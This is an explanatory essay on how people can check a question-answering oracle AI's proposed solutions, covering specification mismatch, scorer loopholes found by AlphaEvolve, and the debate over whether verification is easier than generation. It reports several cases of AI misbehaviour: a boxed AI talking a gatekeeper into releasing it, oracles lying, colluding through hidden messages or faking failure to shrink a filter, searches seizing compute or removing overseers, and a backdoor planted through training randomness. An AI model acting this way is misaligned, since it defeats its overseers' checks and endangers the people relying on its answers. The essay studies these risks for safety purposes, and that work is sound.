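# Checking an oracle's proposed solutions: human review, verification tools and panels of oracles that share one specification

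## Oracles, specifications and two kinds of check

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It affects the world only when a person reads its text and acts on it. The idea comes from a long argument about how people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of that argument, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By 2008 the proposal came up often enough that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky could set out the usual conversation about it line by line in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008).

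Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a system that has no physical manipulators and interacts with people only through text messages. Its hardware might sit in a concrete bunker, inside a Faraday cage that blocks radio signals. The owners could also restrict its outputs to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to manipulate people.

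The simplest argument that an oracle is safer than a system that acts is that it is easier to contain physically. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares oracles with what he calls genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. An oracle needs only a text channel, while a genie also needs some means of acting, which weakens its containment. Bostrom doubts that a genie's speed and convenience make up for the weaker containment, since its owners could have asked for a blueprint instead, inspected it and built the design themselves.

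Armstrong also argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would build very different machines if each group set out to build a safe autonomous AI, because each would have to put most of its own values into it. If they each set out to build a safe oracle, they would agree that it should stay in the box and answer accurately. Armstrong loosely measures this difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Any one group's values need a much longer description than the oracle's two requirements. By this heuristic, a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though Armstrong tells readers not to take the estimate too literally.

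An oracle might be useful even to owners who do not trust it, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Bostrom's example is a mathematical proof. Finding one may take more insight than any human mathematician has, but a simple mechanical procedure can confirm that each step follows. He includes this use in the entry for oracles in the table of system types that ends his chapter. In the same entry, he lists "multiple oracles for peer review" as a variation on the design and adds that several oracles might allow weak verification of answers.

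Much of the worry about oracles has concerned manipulation. Armstrong recounts informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, typing to a gatekeeper who would earn $10 by refusing to release him. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. Even an oracle that never manipulates anyone poses a different difficulty, which starts with the question the user asks.

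### When the question is a test

Many of the questions worth asking a very capable machine are requests for a thing, such as a program, a drug or a plan. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the programmer writes only a formal criterion of success, and the machine searches for a solution that meets it. A genie or a sovereign would then put the solution into effect, whereas an oracle reports it. But Bostrom points out that if the user then follows the plan or builds the device, the outcome can be just as bad as if the machine had acted by itself, because a powerful search can find a solution that meets the criterion in a way nobody foresaw.

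This somewhat weakens Armstrong's argument about goals. Kantians and communists can agree on what an accurate answer is, but they will not agree on what to ask for. They have to put into the request whatever values they leave out of the machine, so the description is no longer as short as it looked. Yudkowsky made a related objection to the idea of an oracle that answers questions "the way the programmers meant them". He argued that what the programmers meant is not a natural category that a machine would find in the world. Somebody has to specify it, and that is a large part of the problem people hoped an oracle would let them skip. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem in programming, where code does exactly what its author wrote but not what the author intended.

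The specification here differs from the user's intention. The specification, S, is the formal, mechanically checkable statement of what counts as success. The intention, I, is what the user wants, including requirements the user never wrote down and may never have thought about. S can also stand for the set of solutions that pass the test, and I for the set the user would be content with.

A specification mismatch is a solution that lies in only one of the two sets. If it lies in I but outside S, the test rejects a good solution and the user loses an opportunity. If it lies in S but outside I, the test passes a solution the user does not want. The second case is the main concern because the user may use the solution.

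A conformance check tests whether a particular solution x is in S. An adequacy check evaluates the test itself, by determining whether S captures I or at least whether S ⊆ I, so that everything that passes is something the user wants. People conflate the two whenever they call a program "correct" without naming a specification. In June 2026, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety objected to this habit during an exchange about code from language models, in the thread *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, writing that "Code can only be correct with respect to some specification". Another participant had suggested that the correctness problem was now shifting from the code to the specification, and the reply was that it had always been in the specification.

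Checking adequacy is much harder than checking a solution against S. S is a finite text in a formal language, so a machine can, at least in principle, compare a solution with it. I has no written form, so a machine has nothing to compare S with. The adequacy claim also covers every solution that satisfies S, so even after a thousand good solutions, a single one that passes but that the user does not want refutes it.

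### A sorting program and a drug

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. Formally, the specification S requires that for every input, the output b₁, …, bₙ satisfies bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for each i from 1 to n − 1. The oracle returns a program that ignores its input and outputs the empty list. This program satisfies S on every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs to be out of order. A program that always outputs [7] also satisfies S. The user wanted the input numbers rearranged, but S doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

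Anyone who reads that program or runs it once will see the problem. The harmless kind of mismatch is just as easy to produce in this example. If the user types < instead of ≤, the test rejects every program that correctly turns [5, 2, 2] into [2, 2, 5].

Now suppose that the user wants a drug for high blood pressure. The figures here are invented. The test is a trial of fixed design in which the average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, must fall by at least 10 points, and in which each of twenty listed side effects must stay at or below a stated rate. If e(x) is the fall in pressure that compound x produces and hⱼ(x) is the rate of the j-th side effect, then S is the condition

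e(x) ≥ 10 and hⱼ(x) ≤ Lⱼ for j = 1, …, 20.

The oracle proposes a compound that meets all twenty-one conditions. The compound also damages the retina in some patients after several years of use, but retinal damage is not on the list.

This is logically the same case as the empty list. The user left out one requirement, and the solution is in S but not in I. But the user now has a molecular structure, a method of synthesis and a column of twenty-one passes, all of it accurate. The test doesn't check for the harm, so the results don't show it. To notice it, a reader would have to know something about the compound that isn't in the answer, or think to ask about eyes without being prompted.

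### Errors, lies and mismatches

A solution that fails S is an error. For example, the sorting program might mishandle negative numbers and output [−1, −5], or the compound might lower pressure by 6 points instead of 10. Conformance checks are meant to catch such errors, but they catch only those in the cases they cover. Running the program on a hundred sample lists can miss a fault that a proof about all lists would expose.

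A lie is an answer that misreports something. The oracle might state that its program sorts correctly when it does not, or that the compound has no other known harms when its own data contain one. What a check can do about a lie depends on whether S covers the subject of the lie. A conformance check can settle whether the program sorts correctly, so nobody has to rely on the oracle's statement. The statement about other harms falls outside all twenty-one conditions, so no conformance check will test it. An adequacy check might prompt the user to wonder about harm to the eyes and ask for a longer trial, which would fix the test and might also expose the lie. Bostrom and Armstrong both suggest a more direct remedy: asking several oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that they would struggle to settle on the same lie.

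Armstrong proposes sampling when checking every answer is impractical. The users ask only questions that they could solve themselves given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick a random sample of, say, 1,000 answers and check those exhaustively. If all 1,000 pass, the users can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.3 per cent of the answers are bad, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. The sample must be random because an oracle that could predict which answers would be tested could give false ones elsewhere. Bostrom adds that the method doesn't help with answers nobody can verify, since the oracle could similarly predict that these would go untested.

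The figure of 0.3 per cent also depends on what "bad" means. If the users check each answer against S, they have bounded only the rate of errors and lies that checking against S can detect. A thousand programs that output the empty list would all pass, because S does not rule out that output.

Only an adequacy check can detect this mismatch. The solution satisfies S, so the conformance check correctly accepts it, and every sentence the oracle wrote may be true.

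An experiment in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, 2017) happens to isolate this case rather well. It was designed to give an oracle nothing to gain from manipulating its readers. The oracle usually shuts down with no reward as soon as it has answered, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads it, and an automatic system scores it against the facts once they are known. The oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it would earn nothing by manipulating its readers.

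They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits were affected by published forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company is on course to earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, which is correct when the forecast stays hidden. When people read the forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error on its own test fell to zero, but its error when the public saw the forecast did not.

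Armstrong and O'Rourke built that gap in on purpose. The oracle predicts what would happen without a forecast, so a user who wants to know what the company will in fact earn gets an answer that is off by 1.8, even though the oracle hasn't lied and its answer is correct by the test. The design deals with the motive for lying but still leaves the user to choose the test. They limit the oracle to questions that people can specify carefully and in full, because an automatic system has to score the answers. In their medical example, asking whether a treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody actually tests the treatment on the hidden occasions. In the blood-pressure example, that test would measure twenty side effects, none of them in the retina.

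### The person, the tool and the panel

In an endnote to his chapter on oracles, Bostrom considers who or what might catch a mismatch. The first candidate is the user, who sees the proposed solution before anyone acts on it. This check depends on whether the user can tell that a solution passes S but is still not what they wanted. Katja Grace raised a version of this question in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post on the chapter, asking whether someone who heard a machine's summary of a large and complicated outcome would notice the subtle detail that spoils it.

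The second candidate is a separate tool that checks the oracle's answer for the user. It might be a verifier, meaning a program or model that takes a solution and a specification and accepts or rejects the solution, or a more ambitious tool that shows the user what would follow from acting on the answer. Can either kind of tool find a mismatch that the user has missed, and what information about I would it need to do so?

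The last is the peer review in Bostrom's table, where a panel of oracles answer the same question, or review one another's answers, without communicating. Can they catch a mismatch in one another's work if the user has given them all the same S?

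## How a search for qualifying answers finds ones nobody wanted

S determines which answers qualify. Usually many do, and the oracle reports one of them. If some qualifying answers lie outside I, the user's chance of getting one of those depends on how many there are and on how the oracle picks.

In the blood-pressure drug example, suppose that 1,000 compounds meet all twenty-one conditions (these figures are also invented). The user would be content with 990 of them, but the other ten damage the retina. If the oracle picks at random, the user has a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful compound.

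Now suppose the oracle reports whichever qualifying compound is cheapest to make. Suppose also that an extra chemical group keeps a compound out of the eye but takes two more steps of synthesis to attach. The ten harmful compounds lack that group, so they are the ten cheapest. The oracle now reports a harmful compound every time, even though S hasn't changed and 99 per cent of the qualifying compounds are fine.

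The cheapest compound can be harmful even if only some of the harmful compounds are cheaper than all the others. Say the 990 good ones are spread evenly between $100 and $200 per course of treatment, and the ten harmful ones are spread evenly over an equally wide range that starts s dollars lower. The cheapest compound is almost certain to be harmful if at least one of the ten costs less than $100, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s/100)¹⁰. The failure rate is about 10 per cent when the difference is $1, 65 per cent when it is $10 and 97 per cent when it is $30.

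A stronger search makes a harmful answer more likely. In the earlier case, where the ten harmful compounds are the cheapest of the 1,000, a weak oracle that examines only n compounds, drawn at random, and reports the cheapest will fail whenever its sample includes one of the ten. The chance of failure is 1 per cent for n = 1, about 10 per cent for n = 10, 65 per cent for n = 100 and 99.9 per cent for n = 500. So a user can infer little about a strong oracle from a weak one's good record, even if both work from the same S.

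In this example the user might have asked for the cheapest compound, but a search favours some answers even when nobody asks it to. A search that tries short programs first will report short ones, and a program that outputs the empty list is shorter than one that sorts. The oracle could also have aims of its own and choose qualifying answers that suit them.

### Variables the test leaves out

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes a general version of this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, Russell says, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the user cares about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad.

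The word "often" matters because optimization doesn't push a variable to an extreme if the variable has no connection to the objective. The problem arises when the variable competes with one that the objective includes. Suppose a chemist has ten units of effort to divide between a drug's potency p and its safety for the eye q, so that p + q ≤ 10, and the objective is p alone. The best score is at p = 10 and q = 0. Giving q a little weight doesn't help, since p + 0.5q is also highest at p = 10 and q = 0. Soares compares this to a theorem in linear programming that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. To get a safe drug, the chemist would have to give q more weight or add a condition such as q ≥ 4, and both require knowing about q.

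Soares applies the argument to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal for a machine that acts to produce many positive human emotions, as judged by a program trained on faces, voices and body language. Soares sorts the possible outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their size and their moral worth. In ordinary life, nearly all such objects are people about two metres tall. But the machine's objective depends only on the number, which is highest when the machine makes enormous quantities of tiny, cheap animatronic figures. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

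Soares calls the general difficulty the problem of unforeseen maximums. People tend to judge a formal goal by the best way they can think of to meet it. A powerful search also covers ways nobody thought of, and one of those may score highest.

Soares argues that users can't solve this problem by adding a condition each time a bad answer turns up, because the system still maximises the same quantity and moves to the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. If the user adds retinal damage to the list of side effects, the ten compounds no longer qualify. But if another five damage hearing and are cheap for a similar reason, the oracle will report one of those next. Adding conditions this way is less reckless with an oracle than with the autonomous machine Soares has in mind, but the user has to recognise each bad answer before using it.

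Soares illustrates how a simple search can find an unexpected solution with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. They used a genetic algorithm, which mutates designs and keeps the ones that score best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. According to Soares, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator if it had worked on a model of the circuit board that included only the features people thought relevant. On the physical board, it found a design that used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The output oscillated, so the circuit passed. It would presumably have stopped oscillating with those machines switched off, but nobody had thought to require that the circuit work by itself.

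### Does the search need a goal?

The genetic algorithm had no plans and no model of the laboratory around it. Bostrom's warning about unforeseen solutions also applies to much stronger searches, even if nobody built them to pursue goals. He adds that a second danger arises while the search is still running. A sophisticated search may include a plan for running the search, and the plan that scores best might begin with acquiring more computing power or getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

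A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's chapter objected that ordinary search tools are much more transparent than this. Someone who runs a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, can pause it halfway, examine its state and predict exactly what it will do next, and no agent will emerge partway through. The participant thought that only opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, could produce an agent.

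This is a reasonable answer to Bostrom's second danger, at least for solvers of that kind, but it doesn't address the first. The same participant conceded that the solver's final result is hard to predict, and the user receives that result. A perfectly transparent solver told to minimise cost among the thousand compounds would return one that damages the retina, and anyone who read a log of every step would find that it had minimised cost correctly.

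### Loopholes in scoring programs

Mathematicians have recently seen this happen many times with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. The user writes a program that scores candidate solutions, and this program serves as S. A language model rewrites the code that produces the candidates, AlphaEvolve keeps the versions with the best scores, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several, but it also found loopholes in the problem setup, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked a global condition at only a finite number of points. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the scorer checks a thousand values, a function that dips below zero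 only between those values will pass.

One of their problems comes from Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The mathematician Terence Tao, a member of the team, describes the first attempt in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025). The scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made their distances indistinguishable. After changing the score to penalise very short sides, Georgiev and colleagues got polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distances, but none in which every vertex had four.

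The team took a similar precaution with the problem of whether seven infinite cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. They required every contact to fall inside a cube 100 units wide, so that the search couldn't use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit numerical inaccuracies. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments will miss a sofa that passes through the wall between those moments, so the team gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve then did well and rediscovered the best sofa for the original problem.

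*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another study with AlphaEvolve, describes a loophole that involved tracking elapsed time rather than rounding. Geometers remove singularities, such as sharp points on a surface, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To show that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of the singularity's severity that goes down at every step. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that used indicators of elapsed time, such as how many objects of a certain kind the blow-ups had created so far. A function that counts down with each step will always decrease, whether or not the singularity is getting any better.

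In all these cases, experts knew what a real solution would look like, and most of the false ones were easy to recognise once somebody looked. That probably makes mathematics a favourable setting for checking. The papers can also report only the loopholes that somebody noticed.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a formal proof can meet the specification without being what anyone wanted. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small trusted program checks a proof and accepts it only if every step follows. This check is exact, but it only shows that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which may differ from the one they meant to prove.

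In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, a Lean version of Erdős problem 124, which had been open for about thirty years. Aristotle proved it within hours. In the Lean community's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof was short, about the level of a competition problem, and appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment in which Tao said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without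 it the problem followed from a known result.

Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved a correct formalisation of a question Erdős asked in at least one place, so the mismatch didn't come from the translation into Lean. A translation error did originally add an unintended hypothesis to the Lean statement, but according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026) the proof didn't rely on it. It remains unclear what Erdős, who died in 1996, wanted. Bloom speculated that he knew the easy argument, meant the harder problem and wrote it down wrong. But Bloom also pointed out that Erdős and his co-authors hadn't mentioned the easy argument in their original paper, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it.

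*Formal Conjectures* describes the collection from which Alexeev took the statement. The collection contains 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Google DeepMind maintains it with outside contributors, who have corrected 291 misstatements so far. One faulty definition said that a polynomial has odd coefficients if the coefficient of every power of x is odd. But every power above the highest one in a polynomial has a coefficient of zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients was automatically true.

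The maintainers regularly run automated provers over the whole collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find misstatements. The reason is the same as with the cheapest compound, except that the search favours statements that are easy to settle instead of compounds with a low price. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 open conjectures contain a slip that makes them easy, and that a prover settles half of those but only one in 200 of the rest. It will settle 10 misstated conjectures and about 5 genuine ones, so the 2 per cent that are misstated will account for about two thirds of its successes.

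An expert can sometimes fix the problem statement and try again. Erdős problem 728 was vaguely worded, and the first machine proof settled a version that Erdős probably hadn't intended. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) writes up a later proof, by Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, of the intended version.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind sweep through Erdős's problems in which people graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5 per cent "meaningfully correct". But the rest include ordinary mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system answered the wrong question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that even the good results include both new solutions and ones that the system found in the existing literature.

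Machines have also helped produce major results where the formal statement held up. In 2026, Levent Alpöge used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps. A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against the statement of the conjecture already in the DeepMind collection. People had written and reviewed that statement before anyone had a solution, so neither the search nor excitement about its result could influence the wording.

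### Choosing at random

If the selection rule causes most of the harm, the user could try to take the choice away from the oracle. The AI Alignment Forum post *how to safely use an optimizer* describes a way to do this even when the oracle may be trying to slip in a dangerous answer. The user satisfices, which means accepting any answer that is good enough rather than seeking the best one. Ideally, the user would then pick one of the qualifying answers at random, but nobody has a list of them, which is why the user needed an oracle.

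The post avoids this problem with a random filter. A hash function is a rule that assigns every possible answer, written as a string of characters, to one of m numbered bins. The user picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and asks the oracle for an answer that satisfies S and falls into bin 1. Both conditions are easy to check.

Let |S| be the number of qualifying answers and |D| the number of dangerous ones among them. Each answer has a 1/m chance of falling into bin 1, so the chance that at least one dangerous answer falls there is at most |D|/m. The average number of qualifying answers in the bin is |S|/m. Because the hash function assigns any two answers to bins independently, the variance of that number is also below |S|/m. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to be far from its average, puts the chance of an empty bin below (|S|/m) ÷ (|S|/m)²,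 which is m/|S|.

So the user wants m to be much larger than |D| and much smaller than |S|. With a trillion qualifying answers (|S|), ten thousand of them dangerous (|D|), and a hundred million bins (m), the chance that the bin contains a dangerous answer is at most 1 in 10,000, and so is the chance that it is empty. On average, the oracle still has 10,000 answers to choose from. The post argues that |S| should usually be many orders of magnitude larger than |D|, because plans that also secretly serve some other purpose must be rare, but it acknowledges that how to choose m in practice is an open question.

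The filter helps less with the thousand compounds. With 100 bins, about ten compounds remain, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10 per cent, the same as for the weak oracle that looked at ten. With 500 bins the risk falls to 2 per cent, but the bin is empty about 14 per cent of the time. If the user keeps drawing new filters until one yields an answer, adding bins will bring the failure rate down towards 1 per cent, the rate for a random pick, but no lower. The user also loses most of the benefit of asking for a cheap drug, since a randomly chosen good compound costs $150 on average and the cheapest costs about $100.

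These figures assume that the oracle answers whenever it can. It might instead falsely report that it found nothing, so that the user reduces m until a dangerous answer fits. The post warns against reducing m for this reason, and suggests comparing the results of different oracles.

The method's more basic assumption is that most of the answers that satisfy S also satisfy I, since it picks among them at random. A footnote in the post asks the user to set the threshold so that most of the satisficing outputs are safe. A critic replied that for many ordinary requests, a good plan would normally include steps such as letting the oracle out of its box, so dangerous answers would not be rare. The author agreed that the method suits only goals that most satisficing answers achieve without such steps, and wrote in the discussion of *how to safely use an optimizer* that the footnote should have been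 more prominent. He thought all forms of soft optimisation, meaning methods that deliberately stop short of the best score, probably share this limit.

With 990 good compounds out of 1,000, the assumption holds by construction, but it fails badly for the sorting program. S requires only that the output be a list in ascending order. There are endlessly many ways to turn each input into an ascending list, and exactly one of them is sorting, so a random pick would almost never sort the input. For a real drug trial, nobody knows what proportion of qualifying compounds are good, and it can't be worked out from S. To estimate it, someone would have to judge a random sample of those compounds against I.

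## Checking by looking at the proposed solution

Somebody has to look at a solution to judge it against I. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand could try dividing by each prime in turn and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Confirming the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. This difference in effort grows with the size of the number. When the number has many hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary machine.

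The multiplication is a conformance check. It shows that the user has what they wanted only if they wrote S with some care. For example, if S requires two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, then 1 × 8,051 passes. Any user would notice the problem, because they can see the whole answer and know what they need it for.

### Valid answers that still do harm

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how much a person could get from a hostile machine by relying on checks of this kind. He imagines a genie, far cleverer than all human scientists, that wants to destroy civilisation and can speak only through a filter. The owner asks for something a machine can check automatically, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the filter blocks everything that fails the check. Christiano thinks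 this is far too dangerous, because a valid proof could also contain a coded threat that manipulates the reader, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

In Christiano's second version, the owner sees only whether the genie produced a valid proof. The owner promises to release any genie that succeeds and destroy any that fails, and uses a new genie for each question. The owner first asks for a proof one binary digit long, then two, and so on until a genie finds one. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continues digit by digit until the whole proof is known. This yields the shortest valid proof, and the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, so no genie has chosen it. This simple procedure takes about two questions per digit. Christiano estimates that a cleverer one could extract a proof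 a trillion digits long with about 80 questions.

Readers objected that the genies might cooperate. Each could withhold every proof except one containing a hidden message, and accept destruction so that a later machine could escape. Christiano eventually added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

Even if the procedure had worked, it would only have stopped the genie from influencing which valid answer the owner gets. Christiano points out that the owner would still be in trouble if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity. The procedure also has its own selection rule, which is to return the shortest answer, much like a search that tries short programs first.

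The owner therefore also needs an adequacy check, which takes more than comparing the answer with S. Someone has to work out what would happen if people used the solution, and then recognise whether they would mind. Both steps are trivial for 1 × 8,051, but for the blood-pressure drug the first step is the hard one, because the molecular structure doesn't show the retinal damage.

### The dispute over powerful answers

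Yudkowsky thinks no answer from an AI will be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. The answer would have to enable what he calls a pivotal act, a step large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He argues that a powerful system searches options people never consider, and that nobody understands the world well enough to predict what its answers will do. A plan that achieves what people can't must also rely on facts they don't have. If people could follow all the plan's effects in advance, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compares the situation to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold. A system that understands its situation could also choose its answers to deceive the people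 inspecting them.

His argument that people can't check a plan if they lack the facts behind it is open to question, because an oracle can supply some of those facts along with the plan. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably contain new ideas, but a mechanical procedure could still check it line by line. A plan for the physical world has no such procedure, so people would have to test the facts it relies on. They might ask the oracle for design tools instead of finished designs, test the tools' predictions one at a time, and choose the designs themselves. This would leave more of the choice to people, though they would still have to think of the right predictions to test.

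In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that it doesn't match experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejects the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act, and argues that AI systems could reduce the danger in many ways, such as by doing research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and producing convincing demonstrations of the risk. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining abilities they learned on smaller tasks that gave quick feedback, in collaborations that initially involve many people.

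If Christiano is right about this, people will mostly have to check modest pieces of work, often with results they can see soon. That would make faults in each piece easier to find, but the project as a whole could still be unacceptable even if every piece were acceptable.

Christiano admits that he gives most of his objections without argument. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible. This is close to the problem of specification mismatch. He is more hopeful about training against a reward function that gets smarter along with the system.

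### Easier to check, or easy to check?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people have inferred too much from the conjecture that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. P is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can verify quickly. If the conjecture is true, some problems with easily verified solutions are much harder to solve than to verify. But the conjecture only concerns problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and it leaves open how many of the problems people care about are of that kind.

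Wentworth's counterexample is a request for a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, since a single line that prints a word will do, but checking a proposed program can be impossible because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

Defenders of checking answer that users can reject any program they doubt. If they can't tell whether it stops, for example, they can ask for a simpler one. This works well if the supplier is just careless, but Wentworth worries about a supplier that searches for programs that look obviously fine and aren't. A user has to consider every possible input to show that a program sorts correctly, while such a supplier needs only one input on which the program fails.

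Faults are easier to confirm than to find, so it helps the user if somebody else finds them first. A security hole might take a month to find but five minutes to confirm when someone demonstrates the attack. Defenders add that in contests for deliberately deceptive code, lay readers can usually recognise the trick soon after someone points it out. Wentworth considers the shortage of known exceptions weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice them. He also cites jury trials, where juries are unreliable even though each side's lawyers point out the other's mistakes.

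This argument applies to adequacy too. A user who hasn't thought of eye damage can still order a longer trial of a compound to check for it, but someone has to suggest the risk first. Proposals for debate between models, in which AI systems point out each other's faults to a human judge, depend on the same idea.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano really disagree about whether verification is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than generation. The difference matters to an oracle's user, who has limited time. Let g be the time the user would need to find a solution, v the time to check one, and b the time available. Verification is easier than generation if v < g, but the user needs v ≤ b. Suppose that a laboratory would take fifty years to find a drug and ten years to find its long-term harms. Checking is five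 times faster than finding, but still too slow for someone who must decide within a year.

### Leike's evidence from ordinary work

Jan Leike made the most detailed case for human checking in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he wrote while at OpenAI. He points out that football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies, he adds, spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and still learn something from doing so.

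His best figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, or about 1 per cent of the effort. Yet committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. For the papers rated highest, they agreed on acceptance 94 per cent of the time.

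The 77 per cent agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent of the time. Two committees can also agree because they have the same blind spots. Leike recognises that critics doubt whether NeurIPS papers advance human knowledge, and claims only that evaluating a paper is easier than writing one when the task is to get it accepted, which makes the evaluation a conformance check with the reviewers' standards as S.

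His exceptions are more relevant to an oracle's user. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check whether a pill contains what's on the label without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products are often widespread. A reviewer who won't run a piece of code in case it does damage may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw in it.

Leike also describes a malicious AI that plants a back door in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it. Human reviewers who have never heard of this trick would read the training code and miss the flaw. They would have all the relevant text but not know which part matters. The user who reads the drug's structure has much the same difficulty, even though no one has hidden anything.

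Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that many methods for making models safe depended on this. Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, he expects safety work to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard tasks with no clear-cut right answer, and made little progress.

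He was nevertheless more optimistic than before. He argues that people need only build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, and that experts in the field will be able to follow its work. This claim is narrower than the one in his 2022 essay because it concerns a system no better than its reviewers in a subject they know well.

### Asking for a preview

The user might ask the oracle to describe what would happen if somebody acted on its answer. Bostrom discusses a similar preview for genies and sovereigns, which could describe their planned actions before taking them. Grace explains in *Superintelligence 15* why a preview might not help, even if the machine sincerely tries to serve the user.

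A large outcome has far more details than anyone can read, so the machine has to summarise, and it needs some idea of what the user cares about to choose which details to include. If it is wrong about the user's values and doesn't know where, it has no reason to draw attention to the detail that would make them refuse. If it understood perfectly how much they would hate that detail, it would presumably have chosen another plan. According to Grace, a preview helps between these extremes, when the machine suspects that something might bother the user but isn't sure.

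Suppose the oracle can predict 10,000 effects of the blood-pressure compound and puts fifty of them in a summary. If it picks them at random, the summary has a 0.5 per cent chance of including the damage to the retina. The chance may be even lower if the oracle picks the effects most relevant to the user's twenty-one conditions, since none of those conditions is about the eyes.

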